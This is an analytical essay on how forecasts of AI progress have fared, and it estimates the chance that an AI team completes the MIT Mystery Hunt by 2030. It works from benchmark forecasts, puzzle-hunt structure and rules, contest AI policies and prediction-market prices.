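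*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader group that answers questions about AI at regular intervals. Its median expert reportedly expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest programming. GPT-5.2, already available in January 2026, scored 33% on one set of those problems. Scores on other sets could be lower, but the error is similar in size to the one on Cybench. The median also leaves out much of the range of opinion, because disagreement between the experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

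### Forecasts that expected too much

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade", and lists the forecasts for MATH as an example. But people tend to collect the cases in which AI did better than expected. Cases in which it fell short of expectations rarely get attention, so a fair count requires searching for them deliberately.

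Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to beat the best human players of StarCraft and Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021. They were 90% sure about Angry Birds. None of this had happened by 2023, when Alexander graded the answers. Of the 12 milestones he could score, six came earlier than the median forecast date and six came later or had not yet happened.

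By contrast, AI had reached nine of the 2022 survey's milestones by the time Alexander wrote, all before the median forecast date. The respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey. The respondents expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten a former champion in 2019.

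Alexander suggests that people have a rough sense of how many years away a hard problem should sound, and give about the same number whenever they are asked. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. The Putnam milestone is an exception, since its date moved 24 years earlier. If Alexander is right, forecasters' dates are too late when progress speeds up and too early when it slows down, rather than consistently biased against AI.

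Forecasters on Metaculus' "weakly general AI" question have not kept the event a fixed number of years away. The question asks when a single system will pass several tests, including a school exam and a video game. According to Hadshar, the median was 2028 in October 2022, after moving six years closer that year. In Metaculus' list of questions on AGI, it was 23 August 2028 in July 2026, having moved later since August 2025. If forecasters had kept the event six years away, the median would have been 2032 by then. The recent move to a later date shows that they can become more cautious even while benchmark scores are rising, but it can't yet be called an error because the outcome is unknown.

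Traders may also have misjudged AI's own forecasting ability. In April 2025, traders on *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* put the chance at 60%. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews 11 analyses, Metaculus' professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026. The professionals are probably harder to beat than the whole community, so the traders were not clearly wrong, but they were at least not too pessimistic about AI.

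Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who finished third in the 2025 benchmark survey, made predictions for 2026 that have had mixed results across subjects. In *Hurtling through 2026*, she counts solving the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO, which was at the low end of what she had expected in mathematics, as achieved. At the high end for games, she had imagined a model that could write ten hours of excellent text adventure from a one-paragraph request. No model had done so when she reviewed her predictions, before the year had ended.

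### A larger sample from Metaculus

These examples are few, and most were chosen because they were memorable. A tournament in which every question counts is a better test. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether the forecasts were biased in one direction.

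For each question, Prieto calculated what fraction of the forecast's probability lay below the true value. If users had expected a score between 40% and 60% and the result was 70%, nearly all of the probability would lie below the result. If forecasters are unbiased, these fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions. They did for the tournament as a whole, and he found no evidence of bias.

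The overall result combined two opposite errors. Users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all of the questions about computing power and papers were relevant to AI. One set was about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The benchmark questions are the closest match for a forecast about puzzle benchmarks, and because users underestimated those scores, they support an earlier date.

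But when users were too optimistic, they were often far too optimistic. The true value fell in the bottom tenth of their range more often than between there and the median. About 30% of the final forecasts were worse than spreading the probability evenly over all the allowed values. Forecasts made two years ahead did no worse than those made less than a year ahead. Most questions closed before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so we can't tell from them how people forecast now.

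Participants in the tournament on existential risks similarly underestimated AI models' test scores but overestimated green technology that had to be paid for and built. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

### How far should a forecast move?

These errors are hard to compare in points or years, since a rise from 5% to 15% is not the same achievement as one from 80% to 90%. Using the logistic curve from the previous section, we can instead measure progress as growth in the log-odds of a correct answer, and divide the actual growth by the forecast growth. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a ratio of 2 means progress was twice as fast as forecast.

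| Benchmark and period | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Actual growth ÷ forecast growth (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021–2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 3.9 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (computer use), 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |

The median ratio for the four tests of 2025 is 1.2. It stays the same if FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified are measured from the higher scores that OpenAI's o3 reached while the survey was open. If a forecaster in October 2026 gives an event a 50% chance of happening by January 2030, 39 months away, progress at 1.2 times the expected pace would shorten the wait to about 32 months and move the forecaster's median date to June 2029.

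The probability changes less than the date. If the middle 50% of the forecaster's distribution spanned about three years, as it did for Metaculus' open-source IMO question, and the distribution was roughly normal, the probability by January 2030 would rise from 50% to about 60%.

A single forecast could easily miss by more than that. The same event would come in June 2028 at the Cybench ratio and in June 2031 at the SWE-bench Verified ratio. The MATH ratio of 3.9 would bring it forward to August 2027, but the later ratios suggest that models no longer surprise forecasters as much as they did in 2021.

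The evidence for any correction also comes from fewer independent events than the first table suggests. One IMO result settled both the bet and the tournament question. Scores in mathematics and programming rose together because the same models improved at both, largely by learning to reason at length before answering. If that development had come two years later, most of the forecasts that now look too cautious would have looked about right. The four ratios from 2025 are related too, since Epoch AI found that performance on those benchmarks is strongly correlated. With so little independent evidence, the record is consistent with either no correction or a correction of a full year.

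The size of the correction should also depend on who made the forecast. The 421 people in the 2025 survey mostly came from the AI Digest's newsletter and followers on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The expert panel, a more typical group, seems to have greatly underestimated results on LiveCodeBench Pro, so its forecasts may need a larger correction. But expecting fast AI progress can't fully explain the survey's accuracy, because participants who expected general AI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not significant.

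In the tournament on existential risks, simply extending the current trend did at least as well as the forecasters' combined median. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, so the result only modestly supports using trends to forecast AI. The trend curves tested in the previous section showed no tendency to predict dates that were too late, so correcting them for human forecasters' caution would count fast progress twice.

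All of these corrections come from scores on problems given to a model. Completing a contest also requires a willing team, rules that allow it to enter, and software that can handle the event. Yudkowsky called the open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and such obstacles can delay a result for a year after a model is good enough. The half-year shift should therefore apply only to the date when models can solve the puzzles, and any further delay before a contest result needs a separate estimate.

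## What does a live puzzle hunt demand beyond solving single puzzles?

To finish the MIT Mystery Hunt, a team has to get through most of its 200 or more linked puzzles in three days, carry out tasks on campus and follow rules that a new group of volunteers sets each year. Because the puzzles are linked, a small change in the share a team solves can greatly change its chance of finishing. In a simplified hunt with ten rounds, raising that share from 80% to 90% raises the chance of finishing from about 28% to about 88%.

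### The 2026 hunt

Over 5,000 people on about 280 teams took part in the MIT Mystery Hunt in January 2026, and almost half played on campus, according to The Tech's *The Providence Bureau of Invest-Egg-Ations wins the 2026 MIT Mystery Hunt* (2026). The winners found the coin on Sunday afternoon, after about 50 hours and about 230 puzzles. Fifteen teams, or about one in 19, had finished by noon on Monday. The Tech reports that all 15 solved every puzzle, but a team could probably finish with fewer. Irpan's team, which came 11th, set some puzzles aside when it expected to have enough answers for a metapuzzle without them.

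MIT's statistics for the 2022 hunt show where teams dropped out: 279 solved at least one puzzle, 128 solved a metapuzzle called The Investigation, 66 solved another called The Ministry, and nine completed the hunt, five of them without hints.

Large teams have an advantage, but size doesn't decide the result. In *Gotta Solve ‘Em All!*, collisteru (2026) recounts that their team, Literally Animal Farm, came eighth in 2026 with 90 people. In *MIT Mystery Hunt 2026*, willflame (2026) describes a group with about 70 active solvers that solved the last puzzle two and a half hours too late. Irpan's team finished with only 32 people.

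The main part of the 2026 hunt, the Kingdom, had nine sections and a metapuzzle. Six harder rounds, called dimensions, surrounded it. In the Kingdom, teams earned points through small tasks and spent them to open puzzles, but they could have only a limited number open at once. In the dimensions, solving puzzles opened new ones. One dimension imitated a casino, where teams spent chips to reveal clues one at a time and earned more by using those clues to answer questions.

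A team therefore had to plan as well as solve. Irpan's team gave the Kingdom less attention as the dimensions opened, and didn't fully realise that its unfinished work there might be keeping later rounds closed. Overnight, its strategists guessed that only four dimensions existed, but two more were still to come. An AI team could lose hours this way even if it solved every puzzle it worked on.

### Tasks that need hands and people

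Some of the work in 2026 was physical. ARGNet's *Gotta Catch ‘Em All* (2026) describes an all-black jigsaw with stars and astrological signs that showed up only under ultraviolet light. The team took almost an hour to assemble it and then had to work out how the signs made a word. For another puzzle, willflame spent 80 minutes printing and folding an origami figure while a friend helped over a call. Solvers of the hot-sauce puzzle had to identify samples the organisers gave them, and part of Irpan's team went wrong by working only from the video clips.

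Other tasks were social. Teams threw paper planes, built toy roller coasters and sent people to live events. In one event, players had to convey words to their teammates by arranging board-game pieces, such as two Uno cards for "dos". In another, they had to memorise the spellings of invented monsters' names, one of which had exactly seven *r*s. The hunt ended with a runaround, a series of puzzles that led each team through the campus. Irpan's team started in the tunnels and finished in a classroom at about one in the morning.

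Human helpers could do most of this for an AI team, including photographing the jigsaw, folding the paper and attending the events. Manifold's *Will a team consisting primarily of ML models complete MIT Mystery Hunt* allows up to five helpers. Irpan's team skipped the slower tasks and still had more points than it needed, so a few people could probably have earned enough.

The interactive puzzles may be harder to hand over to a model, because a helper who plays the game is also doing some of the solving. The 2026 website included a playable game world, and one round used a huge hexagonal grid that the whole team could mark up at once. willflame heard that one section had timed puzzles that several players had to do in sync. A model would have to operate these pages itself, often quickly, and EnigmaEval doesn't test that.

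The amount of physical work depends on who writes the hunt. The 2021 hunt took place entirely online because of the pandemic, so teams needed nobody on campus. In 2025, solvers followed an audio story through more than a dozen MIT buildings, according to ARGNet.

### From a solve rate to a chance of finishing

Suppose a hunt has ten rounds of ten feeder puzzles each. A team must solve seven feeders in a round to open that round's metapuzzle, which it then always solves. The team finishes the hunt if it passes all ten rounds. Seven is a realistic threshold, since Irpan's team guessed that the casino's metapuzzle would open after seven of its ten puzzles.

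If the team solves each feeder with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of passing one round is

R(p) = Σ C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten puzzles the team solves. The chance of finishing is R(p)¹⁰.

| Share of feeders solved | Chance of passing one round (own calculation) | Chance of finishing the hunt (own calculation) |
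|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | About 1 in 4 trillion |
| 60% | 38% | 0.007% |
| 70% | 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 88% | 28% |
| 85% | 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 99% | 88% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 99% |

A team that solves 40% of puzzles, close to Claude Fable 5's score on EnigmaEval, averages four feeders per round. It would need unusually good luck to reach the required seven, and it would need that luck in all ten rounds to finish. A team that solves 80% averages eight feeders and usually passes a round, but it could still fall short in any of the ten.

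The chance of finishing a hunt changes mostly within a narrow range of solve rates. Raising the solve rate from 40% to 70% barely affects it, while going from 70% to 90% raises it from about 1% to 88%. It passes 50% when the solve rate is between 83% and 84%. If models improve steadily, they could therefore go from almost no chance of finishing to a good one within a year or two.

### What happens when the assumptions change?

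The next table changes one assumption at a time. The solve rate is the average before any help from guesses or hints.

| Change to the simplified hunt | Chance of finishing at 80% (own calculation) | Chance of finishing at 90% (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 88% |
| Each metapuzzle has a 90% chance of being solved | 10% | 31% |
| The team can't attempt one feeder in each round | 5% | 58% |
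| One round has a solve rate 50 points below the other nine | 2% | 10% |
| The solve rate is 10 points higher in half of all years and 10 points lower in the rest | 45% | 64% |
| The team correctly guesses one extra feeder answer per round | 72% | 98% |
| Hints rescue half of the failed feeders | 88% | 99% |

Metapuzzles stop even strong teams. Irpan's team began one on Saturday morning, left it twice, and solved it that evening only after the organisers explained which of the team's ideas to ignore. A team with a 90% chance of solving each metapuzzle has only a 35% chance of solving ten in a row.

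Correlated failures can help or hurt, depending on where they fall. If a model has trouble with sound and one round is mostly music puzzles, its failures will cluster in that round and the team may never get past it. A team that solves 85% of the puzzles in nine rounds and 35% in the tenth still averages 80%, but finishes the hunt only 2% of the time.

The effect is different if some hunts suit the model better than others. A model that solves 90% of the puzzles in good years and 70% in bad ones will usually finish in the good years, so at an average of 80% this variation raises its overall chance of finishing. At an average of 90%, the bad years lower that chance more than the good years raise it. Models' shared failures on Puzzling Stack Exchange don't show which pattern a hunt would produce.

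The order of the puzzles also matters. Irpan noticed that the dimensions generally started with hard puzzles and got easier, so a model that fails the early puzzles might never reach the ones it could solve.

Failed puzzles can also block a team when the number of open puzzles is limited. The limit in the Kingdom appears to have been eight for at least part of the hunt. A team that could solve 80% of puzzles would, on average, reach that limit with eight it couldn't solve after opening 40. At a solve rate of 90%, this would happen after about 80. Human teams get unstuck by returning to a puzzle with a new idea, guessing its answer or asking for a hint. Organisers can also raise the limit, as they did on the Saturday of the 2026 hunt, according to *Writing MIT Mystery Hunt 2026* (2026), an account by a member of the writing team.

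### Guessing and backsolving

A benchmark usually accepts one answer per puzzle, but a hunt team can try several. The best example from 2026 is the puzzle "Jumping to Conclusions". Irpan knew four of the seven letters he needed, so he wrote a program to list the possible patterns. Among hundreds of them he noticed OMI???D and suggested a word that fitted the theme. He wasn't sure it was worth submitting, but a teammate submitted it and it was correct. Its author had designed the puzzle to reward shortcuts, so most other puzzles would be harder to guess.

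Models are well suited to this kind of search, but they can't submit every word on the list. The Key Clues Challenge's *Rules*, for a hunt at the University of Waterloo, allow 20 guesses per puzzle, the same limit as in Irpan's online hunt. In the 2026 Mystery Hunt, the wait after a wrong guess grew as a team made more wrong guesses. Irpan's team submitted COINDECRYPTOOLOGY too soon and was locked out of the final puzzle for five minutes, until the organisers reset the limit. Guessing should therefore raise a model's solve rate above its pass@1 score, but by less than unlimited attempts would.

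Backsolving helps most when a team can see the metapuzzle before it has all the answers. On a round with 26 feeders, Irpan's team found the last answer by using a program to search a dictionary for words that fit the metapuzzle. In the simplified hunt, backsolving one answer per round raises the chance of finishing from 28% to 72% at a solve rate of 80%. But backsolving an answer after completing the metapuzzle often doesn't help the team. willflame's team solved one puzzle four minutes before the 2026 hunt ended, hours after it had solved the round's metapuzzle.

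A team can sometimes also backsolve a metapuzzle from the structure of a higher-level puzzle. Irpan (2025) reports that his team did this five times in the 2025 hunt, so a model that failed one metapuzzle would not always be stuck.

### Hints for slower teams

Hints probably do more than any other rule to help teams finish. The 2026 organisers first decided not to give hints to the leading teams, but changed their minds when one of those teams asked, according to *Writing MIT Mystery Hunt 2026*. When the eventual winners reached the final runaround on Sunday, they opened hints for every round, including the metapuzzles.

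Irpan's team then agreed to ask for a hint whenever it made no progress for 30 to 60 minutes. He estimates that this cut eight hours off its finishing time. The team finished its last runaround about 11 hours before the deadline, so it might have finished without the hints, but with little time to spare.

In the simplified hunt, if hints let a team solve half of the puzzles it would otherwise fail, a solve rate of 60% rises to 80% and the chance of finishing rises from almost zero to 28%. A model well behind the best human teams could therefore complete a hunt, as long as the organisers gave it hints as they would any other team. Volunteers write the hints by hand, and in 2026 some were still answering requests overnight, which they may be less willing to do for software than for people.

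### Many copies working at once

An AI team is unlikely to be too slow for a live hunt. GPT-5.2 Pro needed 41 minutes for "Imaginary Factorizations". At that rate, one copy of the model would take about 157 hours to do 230 puzzles, and three copies could do them in a little over two days. The copies could also work overnight. collisteru considers a night shift, staffed largely from Asia, to have been Literally Animal Farm's biggest advantage in 2026, and members of the winning team also solved through the night.

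However, running more copies of a model can't open puzzles faster than the hunt allows, and the copies tend to repeat each other's mistakes. People do this too. In one round, three members of Irpan's team independently had the right idea but dropped it because they had handled the punctuation differently from the website, and they returned to it only after a hint. Copies of one model would probably share such mistakes more often than three people would.

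Using several different models should help more. In the simplified hunt, a solver with GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 77% on Puzzling Stack Exchange would have a 14% chance of finishing, while a solver with the nine models' combined score of 91% would have a 92% chance. The 92% figure is an upper limit, and Mystery Hunt puzzles are much harder than most on the website.

Large human teams lose time through poor coordination. willflame describes about six copies of the same grid in one spreadsheet, with nobody sure which was up to date, and collisteru several times found that another group had already solved the puzzle he was working on. Software could assign puzzles and merge notes more reliably. But someone also has to decide when to abandon a puzzle, and one of the models' main weaknesses in earlier tests was failing to give up a wrong idea.

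### Writers will adapt to AI

Even an accurate estimate of models' solve rate on old hunts may be too high for a future hunt, because writers adjust the difficulty to the tools solvers have. collisteru notes that a beginner with a search engine could now solve many of the first Mystery Hunt's puzzles in minutes. He also quotes Dan Katz, a veteran hunter, who compares the 2026 hunt with the one he helped write in 2000. The 2000 hunt had fewer than 50 puzzles, most of which would take a modern team less than ten minutes each. The 2026 hunt had over 200 far more complex puzzles, yet the winners needed only about 40% more time.

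AI may lead to another such adjustment. In *MIT Mystery Hunt 2026*, a solver who blogs as calvinballing (2026) reports hearing from a member of another team that AI had solved at least nine of the text-only puzzles outright. He asks whether future writers will have to test their puzzles on AI models, and expects writers to still find puzzles that people do better. If writers remove the puzzles that models can solve, the models' solve rate on the remaining puzzles will be lower even though the models are no worse.

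A shorter hunt, by contrast, would give an AI team fewer chances to get stuck. Katz and another veteran, Eric Berlin, both thought the 2026 hunt was too long, and Berlin wants dozens of teams to be able to finish. At a solve rate of 80%, cutting the simplified hunt from ten rounds to five would raise the chance of finishing from 28% to 53%.

### What the rules say about AI

The 2026 Mystery Hunt let teams use language models on puzzles but banned generative AI from the small tasks that earned points, according to calvinballing, who believes the ban was a first. Some teams submitted AI-generated work anyway, but stopped when the organisers reminded them of the rule. A limited search in October 2026 found no published AI policy for the January 2027 hunt. The 2026 winners will write that hunt and could choose a different rule.

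Other hunts are stricter. The Key Clues Challenge has almost the same ban on AI solving as Irpan's online hunt, though teams at Waterloo may use a model to research an unfamiliar subject or interpret a single crossword clue. The organisers compare having AI solve a puzzle to reading the website's source code, because both bypass the experience they designed.

Programming contests have also restricted AI. The Decoder reported that Codeforces, a large online contest site, banned AI from producing the main logic of a solution after OpenAI's o1 outperformed 93% of human participants in simulated contests. Codeforces still allowed translation and minor code completion. AtCoder was more permissive in its heuristic contests, where contestants could use AI for ideas and code as long as they didn't automate trial and error. In August 2026 it banned most uses in the short contests as well.

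AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gives two main reasons for the changes. Models had become good enough to develop and improve a solution from the problem statement alone, so a contestant's own reasoning counted for less. Contestants could also gain a large advantage by paying for better models and more attempts. Both reasons apply to puzzle hunts, although hunts have never tried to give teams equal resources.

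Organisers also worry about losing the people who make a contest possible. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy*, for a computer security contest, argues that beginners lose the motivation to learn when their peers can have a chatbot solve a challenge instantly, and that authors lose the motivation to write challenges. This is a serious concern for the Mystery Hunt, which depends on unpaid work. *Writing MIT Mystery Hunt 2026* reports that its author spent 400 to 500 hours on the hunt and that the team's leaders worked more than 2,500.

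### Bans or separate divisions?

A ban on AI is hard to enforce. Codeforces relies mostly on contestants' honesty, and one user argued that people can easily rewrite AI-generated code to look like their own. An unsupervised hunt team can hide its use of AI even more easily, since it submits only a word. A ban would therefore mainly stop teams that are open about using AI, including any that wanted to show that a model could finish a hunt.

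Separate divisions would let those teams compete without taking places from people. AtCoder plans to split its long heuristic contests into Human Only and With AI divisions. It is also considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, which would reduce the advantage of spending more. Some contests let everyone use AI. COMAP's *Contest AI Policy*, for mathematical modelling contests, warns teams about errors and bias but lets them choose whether to use it.

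An exhibition entry, like OpenAI's at the AtCoder finals, might suit the Mystery Hunt better than a full division. The organisers could give the AI team access to the website and decide whether it could have hints and take part in the runaround, without designing a second event. They would also have good reason to keep it out of the official ranking, because the winners have to write the next hunt. If five people and a set of models finished first, they would have to write a hunt for thousands of solvers by the following January.

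## How likely is an AI team to complete the MIT Mystery Hunt by 2030?

Manifold's question about the MIT Mystery Hunt resolves yes if an AI team completes the hunt, as 15 teams did in 2026, even if it doesn't win. In May 2026, traders put the chance of this by January 2030 at 30%. Splitting the event into four conditions and multiplying a middle estimate for each gives about 17%. These estimates are judgements that illustrate a method, and readers can substitute their own. With the estimates used here, the organisers' rules on AI affect the result more than the models' ability to solve puzzles.

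### The terms of the question

MoyaChen, the Manifold user who wrote the question and who has helped to write hunts, set these terms:

- The team may have up to five human helpers, for data entry and for tasks in person. They can do physical tasks without the model directing every step, but they can't solve an ordinary web-based puzzle.
- The model must contribute at least 80% of the non-trivial puzzle answers. It can search the web and use existing programs, including browsers, as long as it decides when to do so. If the team has separate models for sound, images and text, a model must also choose between them.
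- The hunt must be a new one. The question closes a week after the holiday weekend of January 2030, so that year's hunt counts.
- MIT's Puzzle Club, the MIT administration or traditional media must confirm the result. The team running the hunt doesn't have to.
- Answers gained by maliciously breaking the hunt website don't count until the model solves those puzzles properly.
- If the organisers ban AI, the question resolves no. If the 2029 and 2030 hunts don't take place, no similar hunt can replace them and no AI team has succeeded by then, it resolves as not applicable.

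In a hunt the size of the 2026 one, a team that finished all 230 or so puzzles would need at least 184 answers from the model. The other 46 could be physical puzzles or puzzles whose answers the team got without solving them. In the 2022 hunt, for example, a team that attended all four events could claim the answers to three puzzles of its choice.

The time limit is less clear. One trader assumed that the AI team would have to finish between noon on Friday and about 8 pm on Sunday. MoyaChen replied that the hunt had to be new but didn't confirm the hours. The winners of the 2023 hunt would have missed that deadline, since they found the coin at 7:23 on Monday morning, according to puzzles.wiki's *MIT Mystery Hunt 2023*. In 2026, 8 pm on Sunday was only the cut-off for a guaranteed place in the runaround. Irpan (2026) writes that at 9 pm his team solved the last puzzle it needed before the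 runaround, and the organisers still gave the team a slot at 11:30. The estimates below assume the organisers' closing time, which is a more sensible deadline.

### How much weight does the price deserve?

Manifold's users trade in mana (Ṁ), a play currency. On 30 October 2025, the price was 25%, with 27 traders and about Ṁ17,000 traded. By 9 May 2026 it was 30%, with 30 traders and about Ṁ21,000 traded. A search in October 2026 found no later price. An older entry records a trade at 50%.

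The rise from 25% to 30% may have had little to do with AI. A trader who had bet on no sold Ṁ2,979 of that position, an amount equal to most of the trading between the two dates, and selling a no position pushes the price up. The trader still expected the answer to be no and would have liked to keep buying no until the price fell to 5–10%, but didn't want to tie up the mana until 2030.

Long-running markets often have this weakness, which a comment from Manifold's side on Astral Codex Ten calls a "classic problem". In May 2026, a trader who thought the true chance was 5% could buy 100 NO shares for Ṁ70 and expect Ṁ95 back, a gain of 36% over 3.7 years, or about 9% a year. A trader who thought the chance was 50% could buy 100 YES shares for Ṁ30 and expect Ṁ50 back, a gain of about 15% a year. The pessimist disagreed with the price by more but had less to gain from correcting it, so the price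 may be somewhat too high.

Play money is probably a smaller problem than the number of traders. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) reports that two real-money markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, made about the same mistake as Manifold on an exciting claim. The post attributes the mistake to a shortage of informed money in all three markets. The Mystery Hunt market has some informed traders, one of whom joked that it was a single optimist against every puzzle hunter. But Manifold's traders have also been far too pessimistic about AI. For example, they gave a 4% chance to a FrontierMath score that AI reached four months later. A price of 30% is worth taking seriously as the opinion of a few interested people, but a ten-point gap between it and another estimate means little.

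No other market asks the same question, so there is no second price to compare. Those that come closest are about other contests or about human teams:

- Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists a Manifold question with 35 traders on which teams would finish the 2026 Mystery Hunt.
- Manifold's *Will an AI get a top10 placement* concerned Advent of Code 2024, an annual set of programming puzzles. It stood at 44%, with six traders.
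- In Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* (2024), 11 traders expected an AI system to beat about 98% of Codeforces contestants by 2026.
- Manifold also has a question on whether anyone will win the ARC Grand Prize before 2030, which requires an open-source system to score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in an official competition.
- Solflare's *When will the MrBeast million dollar puzzle be completed?* was about a contest of linked puzzles in 2026, and a person or a team using AI could have settled it.

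In Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros*, 207 forecasters give a 98% probability that this will happen in a forecasting tournament before 2030, partly because a single win in any tournament is enough. By contrast, the Mystery Hunt takes place only once a year.

### Can five people cover the campus?

Marnix, a trader who hunted with about 15 people on campus and 30 to 40 elsewhere, argues that five helpers are too few, no matter how good the model is. They would have to attend events, handle physical puzzles and complete the runaround on a large campus with poor Wi-Fi. Rooms close at 1 am. The helpers also have to sleep, so either nobody runs the model overnight or fewer than five people are available during the day. Marnix expects hunts to become more physical, and also doubts that models will be good enough by 2030.

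AdamK, the main buyer of yes shares in the discussion, accepts that some puzzles could be physically impossible for five people, such as one that requires pressing six distant buttons at once, but is otherwise willing to bet that models will be able to "puppeteer a team to completion". Another trader pointed out that the terms let a model tell its helpers what to do.

MoyaChen replied that in-person tasks take a lot of organisers' time and money, which limits how many they can run, and that a large company could bring its own Wi-Fi repeaters or run a model on a local device. But MoyaChen doubted that an AI agent could do a physical scavenger hunt, and considered three changes to the terms: leaving puzzles that need more than five people out of the 80% calculation, allowing more helpers if the model was clearly in charge, and lowering the 80% to 70%. In the May 2026 copy, the terms still had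 the five-helper limit and the 80% threshold.

The closing time should hinder an AI team less than Marnix suggests, because the hunt website stays open. After Irpan's team left campus at 1 am on the first night, several members kept solving, and Irpan continued until 4 am. A model that can use a browser could work until morning without help, and the five people could sleep in shifts.

During the day, five people would have much less spare capacity than human teams do. MIT recommends teams of at least ten, although calvinballing (2026) notes in *MITMH 2026* that some people enter alone. Literally Animal Farm had about 40 of its 90 members on campus when it first finished a hunt, in 2026, according to collisteru. But most people on such teams spend the weekend solving puzzles, which the model would do instead. Nobody has published how many are busy with physical tasks at any one time, so it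 isn't clear whether five would be enough.

### Four hunts before the deadline

An AI team has four chances left, one each January from 2027 to 2030. To complete the 2027 hunt, a team would need to be nearly ready already. If EnigmaEval's scores follow the basic curve, models will reach 90% in August 2028, leaving only the 2029 and 2030 hunts. MoyaChen has promised to field a team if models seem to be getting close, but the promise refers to 2030.

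More chances help only if the obstacles change from year to year. Suppose an AI team had a 1% chance of completing the 2027 hunt, 4% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 14% in 2030. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.91 × 0.86 ≈ 26%.

If the same obstacles decided every hunt, so that a team able to complete an earlier one could always complete the last, the total probability would be only 14%. The true figure is probably between 14% and the total for fully independent years. The years are partly independent because new organisers can change the rules each time, but a model that can't handle interactive puzzles in 2029 may well still struggle with them in 2030.

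### Multiplying four conditions

The next table covers all four hunts together. Each probability assumes the conditions above it are met. The last column shows the final result when one input takes its low or high value and the other three keep their middle values.

| Condition | Low | Middle | High | Final result, low to high (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system can solve enough of the puzzles | 40% | 70% | 90% | 10% to 22% |
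| The rules admit it | 25% | 60% | 90% | 7% to 26% |
| A team enters within the limits | 50% | 75% | 95% | 12% to 22% |
| The team finishes in time and gets confirmation | 30% | 55% | 80% | 9% to 25% |
| All four multiplied | 1.5% | 17% | 62% | |

The estimate for solving ability depends on the hard puzzles. The earlier projections for January 2030 have AI solving between 12% and 95% of EnigmaEval's hard split, while a team in the simplified hunt needed about 83% for an even chance of finishing. The low input allows for slow progress on hard puzzles and for puzzle writers adapting to AI. The middle input starts at 60%, since Scale Labs' top five doesn't include the newest models, and the half-year correction for forecasters' past caution raises it to about 70%. The high input assumes that AI will become able to solve hard hunt puzzles as suddenly as it did the ARC-AGI-3 games.

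The rules are difficult to predict because organisers tend to restrict AI once it becomes good enough to affect the results, which is also when an AI team would want to enter. Computer security contests known as capture-the-flag (CTF) seem to have reached this point in 2026. According to sylvie (2026), who helped run one, players widely believe that nobody could place well in a recent qualifier without using AI. In response, LakeCTF banned generative AI completely, UMassCTF (2026) created an "Old Fashioned" division, and KalmarCTF let teams that declared little AI use appear on a separate scoreboard without prizes.

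Only LakeCTF's approach would exclude an AI team. A separate division or an exhibition entry would probably satisfy the Manifold terms, which don't require the organisers to recognise the AI team as a finisher. The 2026 Mystery Hunt allowed language models on its puzzles, and a ban in one year would not bind the next year's writers. But Irpan would prefer puzzle hunts to ban language models, and the low input assumes that most future writers will agree. Some organisers welcome AI, such as Salesforce, which promoted its assistant, Slackbot, as a help with the Million Dollar Puzzle. However, Salesforce had a product to sell, while the Mystery Hunt's writers are volunteers.

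If models are good enough and the rules allow them, somebody will probably enter an AI team. The computing could cost a few thousand dollars, and AI companies have been eager to compete in public. OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals, which offered a 600,000 yen "Humanity Prevails Award" to anyone who beat the AI and finished first, according to The Decoder. But a company might bring more than five people or let its engineers choose which model gets each puzzle. That team could finish the hunt without meeting Manifold's terms, so the middle input is 75% instead of 90% or more.

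The last condition covers everything that can go wrong during the weekend. About 5% of teams finished in 2026. In 2022, according to MIT, nine of the 303 teams that submitted an answer finished, or 3%. Many of those teams never expected to finish, so these base rates are too low for a system that can already solve most of the puzzles. The middle input of 55% is roughly halfway between 28% and 88%, the chances of finishing the simplified hunt at solve rates of 80% and 90%.

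Even a strong team could run out of time, because the length of the hunt varies. The 2023 winners finished less than three hours before the official end. In *MITMH24*, chaoticiak (2024), whose 37-member team came third that year, reports that the first five teams in 2024 finished between 5:21 and 7:44 in the morning. An AI team might solve individual puzzles faster than these teams, but some designs make every team wait. The 2026 writers tested a round in which a game would reveal clues gradually, then replaced the game with quests. In *Writing MIT Mystery Hunt 2026*, one of them describes the game as an "artificial time wall". Confirming a finish should be much easier, since a report in The Tech would probably count as traditional media.

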